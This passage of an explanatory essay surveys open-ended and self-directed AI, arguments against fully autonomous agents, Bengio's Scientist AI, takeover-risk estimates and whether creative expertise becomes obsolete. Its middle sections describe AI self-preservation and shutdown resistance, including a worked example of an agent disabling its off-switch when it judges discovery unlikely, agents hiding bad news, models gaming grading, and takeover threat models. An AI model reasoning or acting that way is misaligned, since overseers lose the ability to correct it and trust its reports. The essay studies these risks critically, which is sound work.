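Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there no longer earns a high score, so the search moves on. Novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer attempts than the ordinary method. On harder mazes it nearly always succeeded, while the ordinary method nearly always failed. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further.

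Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search is no panacea. A maze has a limited number of places to finish, whereas most real problems allow endless new but useless behaviour. The experimenters also helped the search considerably by choosing to measure novelty by finishing position.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images that users had already bred on Picbreeder and set them as targets for the same algorithm. It failed to recreate the complex images and recreated the simpler ones only with needlessly large networks. Users had bred one of the site's best-known images, a skull, in 74 generations, through a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, all of which an algorithm searching for a skull would have rejected.

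However, this experiment both added a target and replaced people's choices with a measure of resemblance, so the failure may show the value of human taste as much as the harm done by objectives. The result also does not help someone who needs a particular thing, since Picbreeder's users rarely managed to breed a butterfly when they set out to.

### Curiosity as a reward

A learner with no assigned target needs another basis for choosing between activities. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improvement in its own predictions. For example, if its error on a new skill falls from 8 to 5 with practice, the program earns 3 points. It earns nothing from a skill it has mastered, where the error stays at 0, or from television static, where the error stays at 10. If it were rewarded for surprise instead, it would keep watching the static indefinitely,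 because its error there would stay high.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tried this rule on a robot dog in 2007. They put the robot on a baby's play mat and let it choose what to practise. It began with simple movements and later moved on to biting one toy and batting another.

Later researchers built agents that set themselves explicit goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call these agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", because they generate both their goals and the signals they learn from. Such an agent might choose to stack two blocks, judge for itself whether it has succeeded, and then try three. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe the resulting sequence,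 from easy goals to hard ones, as a self-made curriculum. There is some recent evidence that undirected practice also helps language-model agents. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found that agents left without a task on a simulated island generally did better on four set tasks afterwards.

### A definition of open-endedness

A system that sets its own tasks could still run out of new ones, or produce tasks that teach nothing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be proofs, game strategies or tasks. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error. E denotes the average over any randomness in the system. The system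 is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, less predictable artifacts are always still to come.
- **Learnability:** for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the series the observer has seen, the better it predicts any given later artifact.

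Once the observer has learned the overall pattern of television static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so static fails the novelty requirement. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability requirement because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Suppose a system publishes a list each day by adding one invented word to the previous day's list, and the error is the number of words the observer fails to predict. After t days, the observer knows all of list T except the T − t words still to be added, so the error is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. On day 2, the error is 3 for list 5 and 4 for list 6, which shows novelty because the later list is harder to predict. By day 4, the error for list 5 has fallen to 1, which shows learnability because the observer predicts the same list better after seeing more of the earlier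 ones.

This series is open-ended but worthless. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features matter by choosing the error measure, so the definition is only as good as that choice. They warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an advanced alien. A language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for anyone able to learn all the patterns in that text.

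No experiment could strictly confirm that a system is open-ended, because the conditions cover an endless series of outputs. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a version of the definition with a time limit. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it would have to create knowledge that no fixed dataset contains. This is plausible for a system that has to keep making discoveries, but less clear for one that only does a wide range of existing jobs better than any person. Their description of superhuman intelligence seems to cover both.

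### Assistants that don't wait to be asked

Even without superintelligence, AI systems that set their own tasks can be useful, because people can't ask for help with things they haven't noticed, such as the drop in a television's price that OpenAI's Dot spotted. Someone with a hundred small chores may also spend nearly as long describing them as doing them. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and diet for months and changes its advice as trends appear. An assistant that waited for questions would miss many of those trends.

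The value of this depends on whether the assistant makes a suggestion or acts without asking when it notices something. Suppose a useful suggestion saves 20 minutes and a useless one takes a minute to dismiss. Suggestions then save time overall if more than one in 21 is useful. If the assistant acts without asking, and each mistake takes 200 minutes to repair, it must be right more than ten times in eleven to save time overall. The case for letting assistants choose tasks is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them carry out those tasks without approval.

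### What supporters say about safety

Few supporters claim that self-direction is currently safe. Silver and Sutton concede that agents pursuing long-term goals would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that reasoning unlike human thought would be harder to interpret. But they also see some advantages. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. Developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, well before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Progress that depends on physical experiments, such as drug trials, would also take time.

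Gradual correction depends on people noticing the problem early and on the agent having an accurate measure of their satisfaction. An agent might raise that measure by hiding bad news. Physical experiments do slow an agent down in medicine, but not in software or mathematics, where it can make millions of attempts on a computer.

Another common reply is to keep the experiments inside simulated worlds, where a robot that falls off a cliff harms nobody and researchers can stop the program. Clune proposed simulation as a way to train AI-generating algorithms, not as a safeguard, and he expected the resulting AI to move into real robots. He called his approach more dangerous than building AI by hand because it might succeed suddenly and because competition between simulated agents might reward violence and deceit. He published anyway because he expected people to pursue the fastest path to general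 AI and thought they should know the risks.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) offer few confident recommendations, but they do recommend studying control in low-stakes systems first. They expect many near-term failures to occur when an agent moves from simulation to the real world, because the two always differ. They write that the designer of an open-ended search is more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. Precedents from biology are mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that Australians released to control a pest left the pest alone and devastated other wildlife.

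Hughes and colleagues want safety work to proceed alongside the research, and they make human understanding part of the goal, because a system is no longer open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its output. This gives developers who want useful discoveries a reason to keep the output understandable, though it would not stop anyone from running a system that had become incomprehensible. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) objects that making such systems more creative makes them harder to control. Most alignment methods are designed to make a system pursue an objective that people have specified, and an open-ended system has no fixed objective of that kind.

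### Claims that experiments could settle

The case for letting AI systems choose their own tasks depends partly on values, but several of its claims can be tested empirically. Researchers could test the data-scarcity argument by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on human-written tasks and the other on tasks it sets itself, and comparing them on unseen problems. If Silver and Sutton are right, the advantage of self-set tasks should grow as the starting model gets stronger.

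A cleaner version of the Picbreeder experiment would use human judges in both groups and give only one group a target. A company could test assistants by letting them do unrequested work for a random half of its users and measuring the time those users saved, minus the time they spent checking and repairing the work.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying control by running an open-ended search for a while, then splitting it into several copies that differ only in their random choices afterward. If the copies ended up with similar agents, designers would have some hope of predicting what such a search produces. If the copies diverged widely, designers could learn little about the safety of one run by testing another.

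## The view that fully autonomous agents should not be built

Some researchers think developers should not build fully autonomous agents, though they disagree about what makes these agents dangerous. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to software that can get around the limits its developers set. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to any system that pursues goals and is more capable than people.

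### Handing over control step by step

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which branch the program takes | How each function works |
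| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

They then examined how rising autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, drawing on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. For some values they found both gains and losses. For example, a more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but its errors take longer to find. For privacy, safety and security, they found only increased risk. Inaccuracy also does more damage at higher levels of autonomy, because errors compound over many steps, as they did in BabyAGI.

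Mitchell and colleagues' best argument against building agents at the fifth and highest level, full autonomy, is about security. At the first four levels, developers choose the code that the agent can run, so they can prevent a leak by giving it no way to contact outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and may be able to create one. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that people should always keep some control. To show why human control matters, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems.

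Mitchell and colleagues analyze what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Their analysis makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, since each level keeps the old ways of failing and adds new ones. It doesn't show that the risks outweigh the benefits at the highest level. The claim of no clear benefit is hard to maintain now if it covers every agent that writes and runs code, because coding agents do this routinely and it provides most of their value. However, the paper's written definition covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent inside a well-sealed test environment. On that reading, the paper asks developers never to build an agent that can remove its own limits, which is a much easier position to defend.

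Their scale also leaves out who chose the aim. Even the sample code for a fully autonomous agent begins with a user's request.

### Why almost any aim favours survival

An older argument concerns what a capable system would do in pursuit of an aim, whoever chose it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It runs roughly as follows:

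1. A system chooses its actions by predicting which will best achieve some aim.
2. For almost any aim, it will do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and nobody interferes with it or changes its aim. These are called instrumental goals, because they are useful as means to other goals.
3. A system that understands its situation well enough will work this out without being told.
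4. Whoever set the aim has not ruled out every harmful way of pursuing it.
5. People will sometimes want to switch the system off, correct it or use the same resources.
6. The system therefore has a reason to resist them, and may do so once it expects to succeed.

The second premise has exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down by noon, but it holds for most jobs people would give an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defends the fourth premise by comparing instructing an AI to drafting a law with no loopholes. Much of alignment research is an attempt to make this premise false.

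Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a job if left alone, and a 10% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it could disable the switch with a little effort and raise that chance to 89%, an agent whose only goal was to finish the job would do so. If its user might discover the tampering and shut it down, tampering would improve its chance only if the risk of discovery were below about 9%. An agent that was bad at hiding its tampering would therefore leave the switch alone, even if it had the same goal as a skilful agent that would disable it, so good behaviour by weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

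In this example a person assigned the job, but the argument still applies. Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess, and Bengio and colleagues likewise apply the argument to innocuous goals that people provide. An agent that decided to acquire more computing power would be setting its own task, even if that task served an assigned goal.

An agent's reason to keep itself running depends more on how long its aim lasts than on who set it. An agent told to find a lease has little reason to stay switched on once it has found one, but an agent told to "help my business grow" never finishes, so staying on always helps. Standing instructions to always-on assistants are closer to the second case. Letting a system choose its own aims adds another danger, because nobody has had a chance to reject a bad one.

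Some people hope that humans could strike a bargain with advanced AI systems. Bengio and colleagues reply that bargains last while each side needs or fears the other. An AI system might keep its side only until it could manage without people.

### Whether current systems have goals at all

Critics can reject the first premise. Mitchell and colleagues themselves doubt that AI agents have real agency, because philosophers usually explain action by beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that these systems have either. Shapira and colleagues left OpenClaw agents running for two weeks, and the agents seldom pursued anything unprompted and kept asking for instructions, which gives little reason to think they had hidden goals.

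In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026 after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents, Bengio replies that the argument doesn't depend on AI systems having inner experience. Saying that a plant "seeks" sunlight helps predict how it will grow. Similarly, trial-and-error training produces a system that acts as though it wants whatever earned it rewards in the past.

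This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. A system whose apparent aims change between sessions can't easily carry out a plan that takes months. But it could do harm during a single long task without having lasting aims, and developers are training agents to persist for longer because customers want long tasks finished. The lack of stable goals in today's agents is therefore somewhat reassuring about those agents, but it offers very little reassurance about later ones.

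### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative, which he and his colleagues named Scientist AI in 2025, is a system that understands the world very well but has no goals in it. They divide agency into three parts, and try to keep intelligence, restrict the means to act and eliminate the pursuit of goals.

The main component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system. The Predictor's training would differ from a chatbot's in two main ways.

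A chatbot learns to continue human writing, including writing by people who lie or scheme. The Predictor's training data would instead record most text as a claim by somebody, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true. If someone typed "ignore all previous instructions", it would register only that someone had written those words.

**The Predictor would get no reward for what its answers cause.** A footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup could make the prediction come true by playing badly. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts after release could likewise learn to make its forecasts come true. The Predictor would train only on a fixed set of past data, so the effects of its answers would not change its rewards. Bengio's team calls this property consequence-invariance.

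The Predictor would also check its own answers before releasing them. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates the chance of harm if it answers, say 30%, and if it doesn't, say 1%. Answering would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42, which exceeds any sensible limit, so the system would decline.

The main theorem in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even with this check:

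P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured ones. It argues that R is tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated false answers about risk, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but the inequality is simple, so the safety case depends almost entirely on these two arguments. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

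By late 2026 the project was well funded, but much of it remained to be built. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The July paper lists what the system for labelling claims must do but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions. The 2025 plan also included a quicker and weaker version, an existing model fine-tuned to screen the actions of other AI systems.

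### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues themselves pointed out in 2025 that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by running it in an ordinary agent loop and asking it at each step what to do next to reach a goal.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A model that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if someone plays the moves it rates highest, the same model becomes a chess-playing agent without any internal change.

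Bengio's team can accept this and still defend the design. Their 2026 paper proposes putting any agency the system needs into separate code, which people can inspect, and having the Predictor check the proposed actions. An auditor can read a goal in such code far more easily than in the billions of numbers that make up a neural network. The chess model might help somebody win, but it has no purpose of its own that would lead it to misjudge a move. The objection is much stronger against the hope that Scientist AI would keep the world free of dangerous agents. Scientist AI can't stop someone from removing the checks, and Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this would take security measures and laws.

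Another objection is that useful work requires initiative. Mitchell and colleagues note that supporters of artificial general intelligence hope it will help with climate change and hunger, and reply that such a system could still leave people some control. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could help design experiments without an agent that has the goal of running them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a compromise in which an ordinary agent still takes the initiative by proposing a software patch, but the system installs the patch only if a Scientist AI's forecast of the consequences meets preset safety limits.

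This compromise has a drawback if Silver and Sutton are right that AI must learn from the results of its own actions. The Predictor could learn from such results only after developers added them to the data for a new training run. It would also block some good actions when its predictions were uncertain. Whether people would accept the delay probably depends on the job, since a hospital has more reason to wait than someone booking a restaurant.

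### The warnings of autumn 2026

Bengio expects misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, because a better optimiser finds better ways to get what its training rewarded, including ways nobody wanted. In October, Bengio (2026) wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that neither the United States, China nor any company was ready to build AI safely. He urged employees who put safety first to resign. He has an obvious interest in persuading people that LawZero's approach is better, though he founded LawZero because he already held these views.

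Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by takeover he meant a world in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people are as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

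A week later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The estimates are consistent, since a constant risk of about 21% a year would give a risk of about 50% over three years. They are one expert's judgement, and he gave no formula for them.

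He and Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards models for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He doubted that companies were governed maturely enough to notice trouble in time, or that their security was good enough to keep a dangerous model from leaking while they withheld it.

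Christiano's remedy differs from Mitchell's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to 12 months. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current method has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves. That would require giving them a lot of research to do. His warning supports slowing down much more clearly than it supports a permanent ban on autonomous agents.

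### Whether anyone can refuse alone

The competition that discourages permission prompts also makes it hard for companies to refuse to build autonomous agents at all. If one company refused, the only result might be that a less cautious company built the same agents and led the market. Governments have the same worry about rival countries. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that safer systems would make an agreement easier, because countries could then have many of the benefits of AI without building the most dangerous kind.

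Christiano argues that competition from rivals can be a reason to pause. If a company's security is poor, its rivals may soon have any better algorithm it invents, so racing ahead gains it little and makes a later pause harder. He told Patel that weak security would make it hard to slow down when slowing down mattered most. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but that he admits few people share his view. The security argument is a good reason to pause work on algorithms, but a weaker reason to stop selling agents based on existing models.

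Bengio wants controls like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He recalls a discouraging precedent in his October essay: the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control in 1946, and the plan failed within a year. Later treaties did limit the number of missiles, which inspectors could count. Agent loops would be harder to count because anyone with access to a capable model can write one in an afternoon, so an enforceable agreement would probably have to cover the training and release of the most capable models.

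## The arguments over whether human creative expertise becomes obsolete

Most objections to autonomous agents concern control. Writers, designers and musicians also worry that machines may do creative work so well that human skill no longer matters, a worry that would remain even if every agent were perfectly obedient. Expertise becomes obsolete in this sense when a skilled person adds nothing that a buyer or an audience wants. People can lose their incomes well before that happens and keep making art long after it, so an argument that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

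### Four jobs in creative work

Suppose a bakery wants an advertisement. The work involves four jobs, and the obsolescence argument makes a claim about each.

| Job | At the bakery | What the obsolescence argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to make | Deciding on a short film about the night shift instead of a discount poster | Machines pick projects at least as well as experienced people |
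| Writing the instructions | Drafting a brief that sets the length, the mood and the shots | Machines can write a good brief from a vague aim |
| Producing the work | Writing the script, making the pictures, adding music | Machines produce work that is as good, and cheaper |
| Judging the result | Rejecting nine versions and seeing what is wrong with the tenth | Machines can tell a good version from a merely competent one |

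One person often does several of these jobs at once. A novelist revising a sentence both produces and judges it. But a machine could take over one job without the others, and the argument succeeds only if all four claims are true. If experienced people still judge better than any machine, a studio that dismisses them will release worse films, however well its software animates.

Human creative expertise could become obsolete even if a person remains somewhere in the process. If a baker decides to advertise and a machine does everything else, the baker has made a choice, but nobody has used any expertise in advertising.

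### What counts as creative

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in a short account for IAI, calls ideas creative if they are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three ways in which people arrive at them:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unlikely way, as poetic images and analogies do. Boden adds in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that even a good analogy takes some judgement of how closely the two things match.
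- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within an existing style or set of rules. A songwriter who gets a fresh tune out of the twelve-bar blues is exploring.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped writing music in a home key.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. She thought that whether a computer could "really" be creative was a philosophical question with no clear answer, and warned that her view did not mean engineers would ever build a new Shakespeare in practice. In her 1998 paper, she had predicted that AI would have more trouble evaluating new ideas than generating them. Her definition of creativity includes value, so a program that generates a thousand surprising melodies has done only part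 of the creative work if somebody else has to find the good one.

### Who expects machines to take over, and why

Few people defend the whole obsolescence argument. Most of its supporters have reasons that bear on one or two of the jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton expects machines to become "much more creative than us", and his argument is mainly about producing ideas. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a large model has about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet holds thousands of times more knowledge than any person. To fit that knowledge into fewer connections, he argued, the model has to store what different things have in common. When GPT-4 had no web access, Hinton asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, since a hotter heap produces heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons produces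 neutrons faster. He thinks models have learned many analogies that nobody has noticed.

This is a plausible account of combinational creativity, but Hinton chose to pair compost with bombs. The answer gives no evidence that GPT-4 would have picked that pair from millions of possible ones, or that it could have identified which pairs were worth attention.

The argument that human skill in writing prompts will become obsolete rests on software that tries many wordings of a prompt and keeps the best. One enthusiast for this research told people to stop writing prompts by hand, "just" develop a scoring metric and let the model do the rest. The programmer Simon Willison replied that deciding which of two prompts is better is still one of the hardest problems in generative AI. Someone therefore still has to make that difficult judgment when software writes the prompts.

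Mark Zuckerberg has the most complete plan for removing experts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, published in 2025, he described a service in which a business states its objective, connects a bank account and reads the results. Meta's systems would make the advertisements, find the audience and measure the sales, which would automate the instructions, the production and much of the judging. This could well work, because a computer can measure whether an advertisement achieves its purpose, but a novelist has no comparable measure of whether a chapter is good. Zuckerberg also has the service to sell, and even he expects that some businesses will bring their own material and that human creators will stay in people's feeds alongside AI-made posts.

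In *AI has taste now, too*, the blogger henryaj divides the ability to judge creative work into craft taste and editorial taste. Craft taste covers matters of form once the aim is fixed, such as typography and the rhythm of prose, and henryaj thinks machines have largely mastered it. Editorial taste means deciding what to keep, what to emphasise and which unpopular thing is about to become fashionable. Models have trained on the archives of *Vogue* and the music site Pitchfork, so they may already have what editorial taste requires. But developers then train them to be inoffensive, and fashion often begins with something most people dislike. On this account, the best tastemakers will survive for now, but there will be fewer of them.

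The historian Yuval Noah Harari went furthest, in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI," including books, law and religion. He argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. He made an exception for feelings that words can't express, since nobody has evidence that AI systems feel anything.

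Harari's claim could cover all four jobs, since people choose, instruct and judge partly in words. But he assumes that whoever arranges words best will take control of everything made of words. Laws are made of words, but they bind people because a legislature passed them. A machine could draft every clause without gaining that authority, unless legislators stopped reading the laws they voted for.

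### Choosing and judging

The most common reply in the creative professions is that people will still make the decisions. Adobe Design's *Taste over haste* says the designer's lasting contribution is knowing whether something is worth making, and why. As a warning, it cites a film that Toys "R" Us made with OpenAI's video generator Sora and showed at an advertising festival in Cannes. Adobe sells software to designers, so it has a reason to reassure them, and one poor film proves little. Picbreeder offers better support. Its users bred complex pictures by picking images they liked, and an algorithm with fixed targets failed to recreate those pictures.

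If the reply is right, skill in judging still improves the result, but that doesn't mean many people will find work as judges. In henryaj's example, one creative director with an AI model replaces a director and three juniors. Clients would have to buy four times as much work to keep all four people employed. Junior staff also learn to judge by producing, so a studio that stops hiring them may run short of directors later.

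The reply is also more convincing about the present than about the future. Always-on assistants already choose small tasks, such as claiming a refund. Deciding to make a film that the public doesn't yet know it wants is far harder, but nobody has shown that it is a different kind of task.

### Art as communication

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) bases his case partly on the number of choices that making art involves. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes roughly one choice for every word. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes only about 100 choices, and the model has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices of earlier writers, which produces bland work, or imitate one of them, which produces derivative work. Chiang doesn't accept that a few big decisions can make up for this. He doubts that a thriller would still be entertaining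 if each sentence were replaced with another that meant the same.

Chiang makes an exception for people with very fine control over an image generator, who he grants could deserve to be called artists. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising his prompts repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. But Chiang expects companies to sell products that give people a lot for very little effort.

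The MIT Press Reader's *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* is more hopeful and compares prompting with photography, which also took time to be accepted as an art. Chiang answers that photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices, more than a few hundred words in a text box can hold. Self-prompting strengthens his point, because an agent can turn a ten-word request into ten pages of instructions without the person making any more choices.

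Chiang also argues that communication requires intention. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see someone, and so can a child too young to talk. ChatGPT can produce the sentence "I'm happy to see you", but Chiang holds that it feels and wants nothing, so it isn't communicating. The words don't have to be original. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry", and a sincere apology is still worth having. He cites a Google commercial from the 2024 Olympics in which a father used the company's AI model, Gemini, to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew it after viewers objected. The girl's own letter would probably have been ordinary, but the athlete would have known that she meant it.

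In a later interview with TU Dresden, Chiang called generative AI "a dilution of intention". He asked readers to imagine a machine that makes a profoundly moving picture at every press of a button, and suggested that nobody could respond with rapture every time. He is probably right, but the reason may be the abundance of pictures more than the machine, since visitors to a large museum can also stop feeling much after dozens of masterpieces.

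Some critics reject Chiang's conclusion without thinking AI art is good. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, shares artists' anger at companies that built models from their work, but considers AI art real, if not revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but disputed that the technology itself ruled out anything better. He found it mysterious that models so capable elsewhere had made so little progress in art. Hinton would reject the premise about feeling because he believes current chatbots have subjective experiences, though he admits very few people agree. Chiang's remarks about how limited AI programs were in 2024 are also badly out of date, but his argument about intention doesn't depend on them.

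If Chiang is right, a letter of condolence from a machine expresses no sympathy, even if no reader could tell it from one written by a person. But his argument is a much better defence of a child's fan letter than of an illustrator's income, because it has very little bearing on what people will buy. Chiang accepts that some writing "simply needs to exist", and the same is true of much of the work artists live on, such as packaging, stock photographs and music for hotel lobbies.

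### Whether models need new human work

Another defence is that AI models only rearrange what people have already made. Chiang writes that most of the choices in a generated image have to come from similar pictures online. Hinton replied, in a conversation with Valence, that human musicians also listen to a great deal of music and take from it. Boden holds that rearranging familiar ideas can itself be creative. Anyone making this defence would therefore have to show that models can't explore or transform a style. Showing that models learned from people isn't enough, because Schoenberg learned from people too.

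A better argument is that models will need fresh human work to stay good. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loop in which AI-made material spreads online and becomes training data for later models, with no guarantee that a person checks it at any stage. Its example is "Sydney", a moody and manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News reports and social media posts about Sydney joined the text available for training, and researchers found they could easily prompt other companies' models into behaving the same way. Models also need new work to keep up with fashion, since a model trained last year has missed this year's changes in taste.

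AlphaProof avoided this problem in mathematics because software could check the proofs it generated. An audience is perhaps the only equivalent check for a song. A music model might therefore improve by testing songs on millions of listeners and keeping the ones they replay. It would then need people's reactions more than their compositions. Even if it needed new songs, a developer might get enough from a small number of musicians, or from amateurs who post their work for free. A need for human material doesn't guarantee that creators are paid. Their pay depends on whether they can withhold their work or charge for it, which is largely a matter of copyright.

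### Whether audiences want a human author

After Harari's speech, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who heads the University of Oxford, told him she would value his book more than an AI-generated one. People admire Usain Bolt for running 100 metres, she said, and would be less impressed by a robot that ran it faster, because they understand how much effort it takes a human being. They still watch the Olympics although animals and machines outperform the athletes. Harari replied by asking which financial adviser she would follow, a woman with a moving life story or an AI system with no life story but better advice.

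They were talking about different kinds of product. A client uses financial advice to get richer, and the adviser's struggles add nothing to the return. A memoir would lose most of its interest if nobody had lived the life in it. Much creative work lies between the two. A crime novel, for example, might lose some readers or none if an AI wrote it. The viewers who objected to Google's commercial evidently cared who wrote a child's letter, but such a letter is unusually personal.

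Tracey's comparison with sport is also less reassuring about jobs than it first appears. People still pay to watch sprinters, but hardly anyone earns a living by carrying messages on foot. If creative work went the same way, a few stars could do very well while most ordinary jobs disappeared. Audiences would also need to know which works people had made, and a preference for human work would do little for authors if sellers could pass off machine work as human. Experiments can test whether readers can tell the difference, and whether they prefer human work when they can.

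### Comparative advantage

The economic principle of comparative advantage offers a defence of human work that holds even if machines become better at everything. Econlib illustrates it with a master weaver who does every task better than the apprentice. The apprentice should still wind the bobbins because the master's time is more valuable at the loom. David Ricardo formalised the principle in 1817, and Smith (2024) applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

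Suppose that in a day an AI system can make either 100 jingles or 20 portraits, while a person can make one jingle or one portrait. If the person paints a portrait instead of writing a jingle, the AI system can paint one fewer portrait and make five more jingles. The total number of portraits stays the same, and there are four more jingles overall.

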